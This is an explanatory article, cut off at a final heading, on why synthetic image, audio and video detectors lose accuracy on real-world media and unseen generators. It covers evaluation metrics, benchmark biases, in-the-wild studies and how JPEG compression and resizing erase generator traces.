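# Why synthetic media detectors fail under real-world degradation and unseen generators

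## What is a synthetic media detector, and how is it scored?

A synthetic media detector is a program that estimates whether an image or a recording came from a generator, a model that produces synthetic images or audio. People do this poorly unaided. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) cites a large online experiment in which listeners spotted fake speech about 73% of the time. It also cites a later experiment, with voices cloned on a commercial system, in which listeners could tell whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

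A detector has to establish a file's origin. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats an image as the result of a chain of operations, in which the first generates the image, by recording a scene or by AI synthesis, and later ones transform or reformat it. The detector has to identify the first operation. Compressing the picture, shrinking it or photographing it off a screen doesn't change the right answer, so the detector depends on evidence of the generator that survives these later changes. This definition excludes pictures that splice synthetic parts into a real photograph.

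Passive detection judges a file from its content alone. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into its output for a matching detector to read. A provenance record is a signed account of a file's origin and edits, attached or linked to the file. Only passive detection needs no cooperation from whoever made the file, which explains much of its appeal.

### Where synthetic files come from

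A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other, one to make images and one to tell them from photographs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney work this way, and the newer FLUX models use a closely related method called flow matching. An autoregressive model builds an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it, much as a language model does with words.

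Speech generators mostly work in two stages. One model turns text, or another person's speech, into a compact description of the sound, and a second network called a vocoder turns that description into a waveform. Many recent systems instead generate the tokens of a neural audio codec, a learned encoder and decoder that compresses audio, and the codec's decoder turns them into sound. VALL-E, which can imitate a voice from a few seconds of recording, works this way. Vocoders tend to leave faint, regular marks in the waveform, as Sun and colleagues explain, and much of speech detection consists of looking for them.

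### From file to score to verdict

Many studies use ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, as their baseline detector. To score a synthetic image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the software decodes the file and, in the set-up that Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined in *Fake or JPEG?*, shrinks it to 224 by 224, less than a twentieth of the original number of pixels. The network passes those pixels through about fifty layers of filters and outputs a number, which a final function converts to a score between 0 and 1. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector calls a file synthetic. Image studies commonly use 0.5, as *CoDA* (2026) does, so an image that scored 0.83 would be classified as synthetic.

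An algorithm sets the filters during training, adjusting them repeatedly so that synthetic examples score higher and real ones lower. The filters can come to rely on any feature that helps, including some that are unrelated to how the files were made. These unrelated features are usually called shortcuts, and the training procedure cannot distinguish them from true traces of generation.

Speech detectors often work on the raw wave. *AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a network that takes in 64,600 consecutive samples, about four seconds of sound. A layer of 70 filters splits the wave into frequency bands, and six further blocks of layers turn the result into a map of frequency against time. The network builds two graphs from this map, one connecting frequency bands and one connecting moments, then joins them so that it can relate an oddity in one band to an oddity at one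 instant. It outputs two values, one for each class. Evaluators reduce these to a single score per clip and compare it with a threshold, as they do for the picture.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose a detector scores six files. The three real ones get 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the three synthetic ones get 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Recall is the share of synthetic files that the detector flags, the false positive rate is the share of real files that it wrongly flags, and accuracy is the share of all files that it gets right. All of them depend on the threshold:

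| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 6 |

The detector is the same in every row, and at the customary 0.5 it happens to do worst.

Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold and measuring the area under the curve, or AUC. In *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982), Hanley and McNeil showed for medical tests that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. For detectors, it is the probability that a random synthetic file scores higher than a random real one.

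If a detector scores three real files at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and three synthetic files at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, there are nine pairs of one real and one synthetic file. The synthetic file at 0.4 outranks two of the real files, and the synthetic files at 0.7 and 0.9 each outrank all three. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

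Speech researchers prefer the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive rate equals the miss rate. In the example, that threshold is 0.5, where the detector wrongly flags one real file in three and misses one synthetic file in three, so the EER is 33%. A lower EER is better, and random guessing gives an EER of 50%.

A detector with a high AUC can still make a fair number of mistakes. *DetectZoo* (2026) tested six speech detectors on a sample of a standard benchmark, ASVspoof 2019. All six had AUCs above 0.978, but their equal error rates (EERs) still differed meaningfully. The paper attributes this to poorly calibrated thresholds, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the EER is measured at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, regardless of calibration. A more likely reason is that good detectors have AUCs close together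 near the top of the scale, even when their EERs differ. If the scores of real and synthetic files follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.978 corresponds to an EER of nearly 8%, and an AUC of 0.999 to one of about 1.4%.

AUC and EER also depend only on the order of the scores, not on their values. Halving all six scores in the example changes neither measure, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would then flag nothing. Speech studies usually calculate the EER separately for each test set, and *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026) points out that the corresponding thresholds may differ considerably between sets. Anyone who runs a detector, however, has to fix a threshold beforehand.

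Partly for such reasons, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, demoted the EER in their speech detection challenge and ranked entries by a weighted cost. This cost weights accepting a fake clip ten times as heavily as rejecting a real one, and assumes that 5% of clips are fake. They computed it both at the threshold that turned out to be best and at one fixed in advance. The two literatures use error terms differently. Speech detection was first developed to protect voice authentication, so a "miss" in the challenge is a real clip that the system rejects, and a "false alarm" is a fake one that it accepts.

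### How researchers build a benchmark

GenImage, a widely used image benchmark, is built in the usual way. Its real images come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a roughly equal number of synthetic images come from eight generators, seven of them diffusion models and one a GAN. ImageNet's category labels were used to steer the generators so that the real and synthetic images would show the same kinds of things. Otherwise, a detector could learn to separate, say, cars from faces. The benchmark has eight subsets, one for each generator, each with a training part and a test part.

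Researchers then train a detector on one subset and test it on all eight. When Grommelt and colleagues repeated this with a ResNet-50, its accuracy was near perfect on images from the generator it was trained on and poor on images from most of the others.

Near-perfect scores can be misleading when the test split comes from the same sources as the training split. The test files are new, but the same generators made the synthetic ones, the same photo collection supplied the real ones, and the same software saved them. High accuracy on such a test shows that the detector can separate these two sets of files, but a user needs to know how it will do on a picture from an unknown generator that has passed through three apps and a screenshot. The difference between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on is called distribution shift, and a same-source test removes it by design.

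It also leaves shortcuts in place. In both its training and test sets, GenImage stores photographs as JPEG files, which lose some detail to compression, and synthetic images as PNG files, which lose none. A detector that recognised only JPEG compression could pass such a test, but it would mistake a fake saved as a JPEG for a real photograph. Grommelt and colleagues observe that this bias both inflates the score and makes the detector worse.

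Testing on an unseen generator, one whose output was not in the training data, is a real improvement. Xu and colleagues argue that when a detector trained on a single generator does well on many others, it has probably learned something more general than one model's fingerprint, though they grant that future architectures could remove whatever that is. But a benchmark can change the generator and keep other conditions the same. *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) took speech by 107 people from one corpus and put different speakers in the training, development and evaluation sets. Six synthesis systems supplied the fakes for training, and the evaluation set used two of those and eleven new ones. The best challenge entry reached an EER of 0.22%, and two years later Jung and colleagues got 0.83% from a single small network on its best run. Those are strong results on unfamiliar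 synthesis methods, but they don't measure performance on a cheap handset or a phone line, because the recording conditions were identical in all three sets.

Later benchmarks vary more conditions at once. For the 2024 edition of the challenge, Wang and colleagues switched to a source corpus of more than 4,000 speakers recorded on diverse devices, used different speakers and attacks in each set, and ran evaluation clips through ordinary and neural codecs.

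For images, *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) starts with real photographs. One model describes each photograph, another turns the description into a prompt, and three or four of 42 generators make images from that prompt. Each photograph stays in the same split as its synthetic counterparts, because near-copies in different splits would inflate the test score. *REALIS* also applies the same filters to real and synthetic images, because a detector could use any trait more common in one class as a shortcut. It leaves out older GANs because the two that were tried followed the prompts poorly and existing detectors caught their images almost every time. On the hardest processed images, the best ready-made conventional detector reached an AUC of 0.550, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

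Keeping training and test data apart is difficult, particularly for speech. *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026) pools clips from several public datasets and notes that the same speakers, source utterances or generators may appear in both its training and test data, because some datasets don't record that information. It therefore also tests on two datasets kept out of training, but can't rule out overlap there either. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (2026), an audit of speech datasets, suggests why this problem is common. Most datasets take their real speech from established corpora and seldom from social media, and many draw on overlapping sources, so even datasets with different names may not be fully independent.

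### "For now"

The hope that one detector could cover every generator dates from when most synthetic images came from convolutional networks (CNNs), which build pictures with small sliding filters. Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues made the case for it in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019). They trained a ResNet-50 on 720,000 images, with the synthetic half all from a single GAN called ProGAN, and randomly blurred or compressed some of them to make the detector more robust. When they tested it on images from 11 generators, it worked surprisingly well on generators it had not been trained on. They took this as a sign that the CNN generators of the day shared some systematic flaw, but added "for now" to the title as a caution that the result might not last.

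In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) tested face detectors across generators and datasets and after image processing, and concluded that the methods were not yet robust enough for real use. Two of the three listed affiliations with both the Dutch National Police and the University of Amsterdam.

Detectors that had worked on one GAN after another then did poorly on images from diffusion models. Newer detectors can handle the early diffusion models but do worse on later generators. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the ready-made detector B-Free is 98.9% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 72.1% accurate on GPT-Image-2.

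## How much accuracy do detectors lose on media from the real world?

The files people want checked can differ from a benchmark in more ways than coming from a new generator. A picture from social media may also have lost most of its pixels as it was shared, carry a caption, or be a real photograph with one face replaced. Researchers can test all of these differences at once by collecting media in the wild (from actual circulation) instead of making it themselves. Such a test can't separate the causes of lost accuracy, but it comes closest to showing how well a detector would work in practice.

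In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered images, audio and video that were either deepfakes or real media somebody had suspected of being fake. "Deepfake" commonly means synthetic or altered media showing a person.

### Where the files came from

Chandra and colleagues built their collection from submissions to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website that checked media for AI manipulation. Journalists and fact-checkers used the site from April 2024, and the general public from that September. They could upload a file, paste a link, or tag the site's bot on X. The collection also includes posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated in Community Notes, which lets users annotate each other's posts. The files came from 88 web domains and contained 52 languages, though nearly four fifths of the material was in English.

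The team removed duplicates and any image or video without a realistic human face. That left 1,975 images, 56.5 hours of audio and 45 hours of video. About 61% of the images and about 35% of the audio, by length, were fake.

Three experienced labellers and four machine learning interns labelled the items. They searched for the original of each item, looked for reports by fact-checking organisations such as Snopes, and examined the file for signs of generation. An image could count as fake if it showed at least three such signs, such as waxy skin, merged fingers or misspelled lettering. They labelled an item fake if any part of it was synthetic. They labelled items that remained unclear "unknown" and removed them from the collection.

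Audio was harder to label because a human impersonator counts as real speech but can sound just like a cloned voice. When no source established whether a recording was real, the team labeled it fake only if it had an audible or contextual sign of generation and at least two commercial detectors flagged it.

### What happened to the scores

Chandra and colleagues chose three open detectors for each medium before running any experiments, and excluded none for poor performance. For images, they used UFD, which adds a single trained layer to CLIP, a general model that matches pictures with captions; DistilDIRE, which uses the way a diffusion model reconstructs an image; and NPR, a convolutional network. For audio, they used AASIST, the graph-based network described earlier; RawNet2, which works on the raw waveform; and P3, which has a component trained on unlabelled speech. They compared each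 detector's AUC on their real-world collection with its AUC on the test data from its original publication. They also fine-tuned each detector, continuing its training on 60% of the collection, and tested it on the other 40%.

| Medium | Detector | AUC on original tests | AUC in the wild | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
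| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 or 0.55 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

AASIST's EER was below 1% on ASVspoof 2019 but 55.2% here. Its AUC of 0.43 means that, given one real and one fake speech clip, it rated the real one as more suspicious slightly more than half the time.

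The paper reports an average fall in AUC of 45% for images and 48% for audio, which *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) later described as a loss of "roughly half their AUC". These percentages understate the loss of ability, because guessing earns an AUC of 0.5, so a perfect detector that became completely useless would lose only half of its AUC. A detector's advantage over guessing is the amount by which its AUC exceeds 0.5. For the three image detectors, the average AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.54, so this advantage shrank from 0.47 to 0.04, a loss of more than nine tenths. For the audio detectors, the average fell from almost 1.00 to 0.51, which leaves about 3% of the advantage.

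At a fixed threshold, detectors that can barely distinguish real from fake media can fail in different ways. UFD flagged 99.9% of the fake images and 99% of the real ones. Its accuracy was 0.63, barely above the 0.61 that flagging every image would score. P3 flagged every audio clip, and because most clips were real, its accuracy was only 0.36. NPR instead missed most of the fakes, with a recall of 0.29 and a false positive rate of 0.22.

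### What fine-tuning and commercial tools recovered

Fine-tuning helped the audio detectors far more than the image detectors. The audio detectors' equal error rates fell to between 15% and 21%, and P3's accuracy rose to 0.86. Among the image detectors, UFD still flagged everything, and DistilDIRE's AUC rose only from 0.52 to 0.56. Chandra and colleagues attribute the weak image results to the small number of training images. In this collection, 60% of the data is about 1,200 images but about 34 hours of audio, or some 30,000 of the four-second clips that the audio detectors take. The shortage of images explains UFD's result less well, since UFD has only one layer to adjust.

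The fine-tuned scores also come from an easier test, because the training and test files came from the same platform and year and were labelled by the same team. This is close to the same-source testing that inflates detectors' scores on benchmarks. The audio results show that these networks can learn to handle material of this kind, but not whether they would stay accurate on voices from the following year.

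The team also tested the December 2024 versions of 22 commercial models from seven providers, including Hive, Reality Defender and Pindrop. The vendors had not seen the test data, and contracts kept individual results anonymous. Because queries were expensive, the team ran all 22 models on a subset of the data and only the best three for each medium on the full set. The best reported accuracy was 0.82 for images, 0.89 for audio and 0.78 for video.

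The image model with 0.82 accuracy was right 99% of the time when it flagged an image as fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. An appendix lists another image model with a higher accuracy, 0.86, and a slightly lower AUC, so "best" seems to mean the highest AUC.

For audio, the best commercial model was three points more accurate than the fine-tuned P3. Chandra and colleagues infer that vendors owe much of their lead to better training data rather than better designs, which seems plausible for audio. For images, the commercial lead was much wider, and the study doesn't show whether more data would have closed it.

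### Which files caused the errors

To find out what the detectors were getting wrong, the team manually reviewed every image and video in the fine-tuning test set, along with a balanced sample of 2,000 four-second audio clips. For audio, they looked only at the fine-tuned detectors, because the original detectors did so badly on everything that no pattern could have stood out.

Silence had the largest effect, with accuracy 35% lower on silent clips. This drop is less alarming than it sounds, because a silent clip contains no speech for a detector to analyze, yet a clip from the middle of a fake recording presumably still counts as fake.

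Background music is more worrying, since deepfake makers often add it anyway and anyone trying to evade a detector could add it in a minute. It was associated with an 18% drop in accuracy and a 26% rise in the miss rate, so the typical error was to pass a fake as real. Other background noise was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 8%, and languages other than English with a drop of about 7%.

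Fine-tuned image detectors were 9% less accurate on pictures with text over them, such as captions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The team also found no significant effects of crowds or skin colour. They caution that the image detectors may have been too weak overall for such effects to show.

These traits don't account for all the mistakes. Music was present in about a third of the audio errors, and text in about 5% of the image errors. Many errors could not be tied to any trait that a person can identify.

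### How far to trust the result

People often submitted files to TrueMedia.org when they couldn't tell by looking whether they were real. Chandra and colleagues estimate that this gave their dataset a larger share of difficult files than earlier datasets had. They still call it directly representative of deepfakes in the wild, but if people submit mainly files that puzzle them, a detector might do better on an ordinary social media feed. Newsrooms and fact-checkers, though, need detectors mainly for the difficult files, because they can judge the easy ones by eye.

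The labelling creates a bias in the opposite direction. Fakes with no traceable source and fewer than three visible flaws were likely to be labelled "unknown" and excluded from the test. Those are the best fakes, so the ones that remained tend to be easier to detect. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

A better objection is that some of the detectors were tested on a task they weren't built for. The three image detectors look for traces of wholly generated pictures, but under the labelling rules a real photograph with one swapped face also counts as fake. Part of the fall from 0.97 to 0.54 must come from this mismatch rather than from compression and new generators. That doesn't help users much, because they have no way of knowing which kind of fake they are looking at.

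The rule about commercial detectors makes some of the audio labels circular. If a recording was labeled "fake" partly because two commercial detectors flagged it, commercial detectors will tend to agree with the label. The authors acknowledge this, and it makes the 0.89 for audio less impressive than the 0.82 for images. It probably also inflates the fine-tuned audio detectors' scores, since they were trained on the same labels. It doesn't explain why the original open detectors scored near chance.

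Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text gives 0.58 as the highest AUC of any open detector, but the paper's own table lists GenConViT at 0.63. The text also reports an average fall of 50% for video and an average gain of 57.6% from fine-tuning video detectors, while the table gives 41% and 27%. All three discrepancies disappear if GenConViT's AUC was originally 0.37. Reversing the direction of a detector's scores changes an AUC of 0.37 to 0.63, so the most likely explanation is that someone corrected a reversed score in the table but didn't update the text.

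A second inconsistency is that NPR's AUC after fine-tuning is 0.73 in the main results but 0.55 in the appendix. The text gives a peak accuracy of 0.63 for fine-tuned image detectors, which fits the appendix. If the lower figure is right, fine-tuning barely improved any of the three image detectors. Neither inconsistency affects the audio results or the image scores before fine-tuning.

### Political deepfakes

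The Political Deepfakes Incident Database, a separate collection, provides a partial check on these findings. It records politically relevant fakes, and real media that people alleged to be fake, mostly from the United States and from 2018 onwards. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested academic, government and commercial detectors, as released, on 232 images and 173 videos from the database.

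The best academic detector reached an AUC of 0.748 on images, and most of the others fell between 0.5 and 0.72. Three detectors from a research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, did worse. One of them was a classifier trained on ProGAN images, similar to the one Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues built in 2019. It had an AUC of 0.43 and missed 82% of the fakes.

The collection contains very few real images, so its accuracy figures can be misleading. Lin and colleagues count 214 fake images and 18 real ones, but their published error rates for commercial tools fit 200 and 32. The academic detectors needed a visible face, and their rates fit 173 fakes and 15 real images. Those rates imply that F3Net, the most accurate academic detector, got 168 of 188 images right (89%) by catching 168 fakes and wrongly flagging all 15 real images, while flagging every image as fake would have scored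 92%.

Lin and colleagues recognize this danger and include a program that always answers "fake" as a baseline. Always answering "fake" doesn't raise AUC, but with 15 real images the AUC estimate is imprecise. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the 0.748 has a margin of error of about 0.11 either way.

The commercial tools' results varied widely. Four of the nine had an AUC between 0.94 and 0.97 on images, and Reality Defender correctly classified 188 of 199 fakes and 28 of 32 real images. Another tool, Incode, had 91% accuracy but an AUC of 0.53, so it barely separated real from fake. General chatbots with vision ranked images surprisingly well, and GPT-5 reached an AUC of 0.966 when asked for the probability that an image was AI-generated.

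These results are better than those of the commercial models in 2024, but there are reasons for caution. Most of the fake images dated from 2023 and 2024, and the tests took place in September 2025, so vendors had had a year or more to catch up. Many of the images were also news pictures, and Lin and colleagues suggest that paid chatbots may have benefited from looking things up, which is a sensible way to check a picture but isn't passive detection. The labels also count memes, cartoons and Photoshop edits as fake, so the scores partly measure how well a tool spots images that no generator made.

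The team also compressed, blurred, rotated and recoloured the files and tested the detectors again. For most detectors, the AUC changed by less than a tenth. The team thinks this is because social media had already processed the files before they were collected. Nearly nine in ten of the images were at 720p or 480p resolution. Another explanation for the weaker detectors is that an AUC near 0.6 is already close to chance, which is 0.5, so it can't drop much further.

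### Half a million face swaps

Pirogov and Artemev (2025), who work at the identity verification company Sumsub, tested six open detectors on a larger but less realistic dataset. Although their paper is titled *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, they made the fakes themselves, using two popular face-swapping programs, SimSwap and Inswapper, on three public collections of face photographs. This produced more than 500,000 images.

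They also altered the fakes in ways that a fraudster might. The AUCs for the SimSwap images, over all three photo collections, were:

| Detector | Unaltered | JPEG, quality 75 | Shrunk to 128 pixels | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ baseline | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| MAT | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| M2TR | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RECCE | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
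| CADDM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| SBI | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

"Enhanced" means a second program, GPEN, cleaned up and sharpened the faces. SBI was clearly the best on unaltered SimSwap images, but shrinking the images was enough to make it rank fakes as less suspicious than real photographs. It was weaker on unaltered images from Inswapper, with an AUC of 0.76.

Some detectors improved when the images got worse because Pirogov and Artemev degraded only the fakes and left the real photographs alone. The damage itself became a clue, which helped detectors that treat compression as a sign of a fake. GenImage has the opposite bias, so it favors detectors that associate compression with real photographs. Pirogov and Artemev's set-up imitates a fraudster who shrinks a fake before submitting it reasonably well, but it imitates a social network poorly, because social networks compress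 everybody's pictures.

Here too, a detector with a good AUC could still classify images poorly. On SimSwap images made from FairFace, one of the photo collections, MAT had an AUC of 0.90, but its accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 was 50.3%. Someone using the detector on new material would have had no labelled examples to help them find a better threshold.

### The newest material

Detectors seem to fail on difficult images even when nobody has altered the images after generation. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites Chameleon as a test set on which the accuracy of leading detectors falls towards chance. Chameleon contains AI images, taken from online communities, that people had mistaken for real.

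The newest video results show a similar drop. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on clips of public speaking from seven recent generators. The detectors' AUCs fell from between 0.76 and 0.94 on an earlier benchmark to between 0.44 and 0.70 on these clips. However, all nine had been trained on manipulated faces, not on wholly generated scenes.

### Do people do better?

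People also do worse on images from newer models. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Das found that US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025.

Other experiments found similar accuracy, depending on how hard the images were. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, a study for Microsoft by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and got 62% right. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used real photographs and Midjourney images chosen to be difficult. Its 165 participants were right 54% of the time and improved little over repeated attempts.

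Epoch's 54% is a rate for AI images only, so we can't tell from it whether people were guessing. That also depends on how often they called real images fake. In the video study, participants caught 52.6% of the fakes, which Shykula and colleagues describe as near chance. But they also recognised 76.0% of the real clips, so they called a clip fake more than twice as often when it was fake as when it was real. Averaged over the two classes, they were right 64% of the time. The best of the nine detectors also got 64% right, at the threshold that balanced its errors, and the other eight did worse.

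Training may do more to make people suspicious of images than to help them tell real ones from fakes. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* that visual training in earlier studies helped people catch fakes but not recognise real images, so they tested a short course designed to improve both.

Chandra and colleagues put human accuracy much higher, concluding that trained analysts are at least 90% accurate and that detectors should be able to match them. When the leader of their labelling team re-checked a tenth of the files, the new labels differed from the originals on 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio files and 9% of images. Most of these differences involved the label "unknown", and for images none was a direct conflict between real and fake. Agreement can overstate accuracy, however, because two people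 who follow the same rules can make the same mistake. The analysts could also trace a picture to its first publication or find the full speech a clip came from, while a passive detector has only the file.

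## Why do compression and resizing mislead image detectors?

Social networks and messaging apps compress nearly every picture users share and shrink many of them. To measure how this harms detection, separately from the effects of new generators, researchers compress or shrink one image in steps and record how the detector's score changes.

*BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) distinguishes two ways that processing can cause errors. A detector lacks robustness when its performance drops because processing has destroyed the evidence or produced images unlike those in its training data. A detector is biased when it has learned to treat the processing itself as a sign of real or fake, because of a mismatch between its real and synthetic training images. Developers cannot restore evidence that compression has erased, but they can usually avoid bias by using aligned training data, in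 which real and synthetic images share the same format and size.

### The traces that detectors use

Many image generators work at a smaller size and then enlarge the result. Stable Diffusion, for instance, first produces a small grid of numbers, which a decoder enlarges eightfold in each direction to make the picture. This enlargement, called upsampling, repeats the same operations at regular intervals and leaves a faint pattern with the same spacing.

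*Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) revealed such patterns by using a denoising filter to remove the visible content from 1,000 images per generator, then averaging what remained. Two diffusion models that upsample by a factor of 4 showed peaks at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel, while a similar model with a factor of 8 showed them at multiples of 1/8. Every generator in the study produced artefacts.

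Newer generators leave these patterns too. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela et al., 2025) describes typical periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels and presents a very simple detector that only adds up the energy at the corresponding frequencies. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the 8-pixel version caught at least 98% of the images from DALL·E 3, FLUX 1.1 Pro, Leonardo AI and Midjourney, but only 30% of those from Starry AI.

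Most trained detectors don't seem to use the same peaks. When Mandelli and colleagues erased the peaks from synthetic images, one of five neural detectors lost about half of its recall, and the other four lost about a quarter or less. The team suggests this may be because developers had trained these detectors on compressed images, where the peaks are unreliable.

The other main kind of trace is irregular fine detail. In photographs, the strength of detail falls off with its fineness along a nearly perfect mathematical curve, and synthetic images depart from that curve at medium and high frequencies. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, measured the departure with a compression network trained only on photographs. For each pixel, the network predicts how probable every possible value is, given a smaller copy of the image. An improbable value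 costs more bits to store. The detector subtracts the expected cost from the actual cost:

coding cost gap = actual cost of the pixels − cost expected by the network

A gap far from zero means the image doesn't behave like a photograph. The gap separated real from synthetic images well at full resolution, less well at half resolution, and hardly at all at a quarter. Most of the evidence this method uses is therefore in the finest detail, which compression and shrinking remove first.

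None of these traces is a general sign that an image is synthetic. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a 2026 review, notes that upsampling traces often reflected the particular software that made an image, so a detector could recognise one production pipeline more reliably than synthetic images in general.

### What JPEG does to a row of pixels

JPEG saves space by storing fine detail coarsely. A small invented example shows what this does to an upsampling trace. Suppose a generator doubles the width of a picture by copying every pixel, so that a gently brightening row reads

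116, 116, 124, 124, 132, 132, 140, 140

on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The regular pairs give the upsampling away. Real decoders leave subtler patterns, but the principle is the same.

The encoder first cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and handles each block separately. For simplicity, assume that all eight rows of this block are identical. The encoder subtracts 128 from every pixel, which turns each row into −12, −12, −4, −4, 4, 4, 12, 12.

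Next it applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to finely rippled. Each pattern gets a coefficient that gives its strength. When the rows are identical, only patterns that vary along the row matter, and the coefficient of the pattern with *k* half-waves across the block (for *k* from 1 to 7) is

F(k) = √2 · Σ x(n) · cos((2n + 1)kπ/16), summed over the pixels n = 0 to 7.

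In this block, only the coefficients for *k* = 1, 3, 5 and 7 are nonzero. The transform itself discards nothing, since the 64 coefficients contain the same information as the 64 pixels.

The loss comes in the next step, quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder later multiplies it back. Steps are generally larger for finer patterns, because the eye is less sensitive to them. The quality factor, a setting from 1 to 100, scales all the steps. With the sample table in the JPEG standard, scaled as common software does it, the four coefficients come out as follows:

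| Half-waves across the block | Coefficient | Step at quality 95 | Value after decoding | Step at quality 75 | Value after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −70.0 | 1 | −70 | 6 | −72 |
| 3 | −4.2 | 2 | −4 | 8 | −8 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 7 | 13.9 | 6 | 12 | 31 | 0 |

At quality 95, the decoder recovers the original row exactly, once it has rounded the pixels to whole numbers. At quality 75, it produces

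114, 118, 122, 126, 130, 134, 138, 142.

The brightening remains, but the pairs are gone. They depended mostly on the two finest patterns, which both rounded to zero. The last coefficient would have had to exceed 15.5, half its step, to avoid this. In a real picture, the scene's texture adds to the same coefficients, so some blocks keep part of the trace while others lose it.

JPEG also adds its own pattern. Because the encoder rounds each block separately, neighbouring blocks no longer meet smoothly, and a faint grid appears with lines every 8 pixels. A generator that upsamples by 8 leaves a trace with the same spacing. When Corvi and colleagues compressed Stable Diffusion images heavily, the JPEG pattern completely hid the generator's. *FAIR* (2026) proposes a training method for detectors. The method raised the accuracy of one detector, PatchCraft, by 18.55 points at JPEG quality 95 but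 lowered it at quality 50, which the paper attributes to the severe block edges.

Generators can reproduce the JPEG grid in their training images. Corvi and colleagues found this grid in uncompressed images from two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs saved as JPEGs at quality 75. The same two kinds of model showed no such grid when trained on ImageNet, where the JPEG traces are barely visible. A JPEG grid therefore doesn't prove that an image began as a photograph or that it has been compressed.

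### What resizing does

Shrinking the image can remove the example's trace just as thoroughly. Averaging each pair of neighbouring values halves the row's length, leaving 116, 124, 132, 140, with no repeated values.

Enlarging a real photograph can leave the same trace as a generator. If a row of pixels reads 116, 124, 132, 140 and software doubles its width by copying each pixel, the row becomes 116, 116, 124, 124, 132, 132, 140, 140, which is the same staircase that revealed the generator. Most software blends neighbouring pixels instead, but blending also leaves regular traces. Corvi and colleagues found an example in FFHQ, a collection of real face photographs that its makers had resized by interpolation. The resizing had changed the fine detail so much that the photographs' frequency curves were indistinguishable from those of some synthetic images.

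Resizing by other factors changes the spacing of a repeating pattern. Shrinking an image to three quarters of its width makes a pattern that repeated every 8 pixels repeat every 6, so a detector tuned to a period of 8 would check for the wrong period.

Many detectors cause this damage themselves by shrinking every input to 224 by 224 pixels. If the original image is 1,024 pixels wide, a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels then repeats every 1.75. A pixel grid can't hold a pattern that repeats more often than every 2 pixels, so the trace either disappears or shows up as a false, coarser pattern.

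### JPEG as a sign of a real photograph

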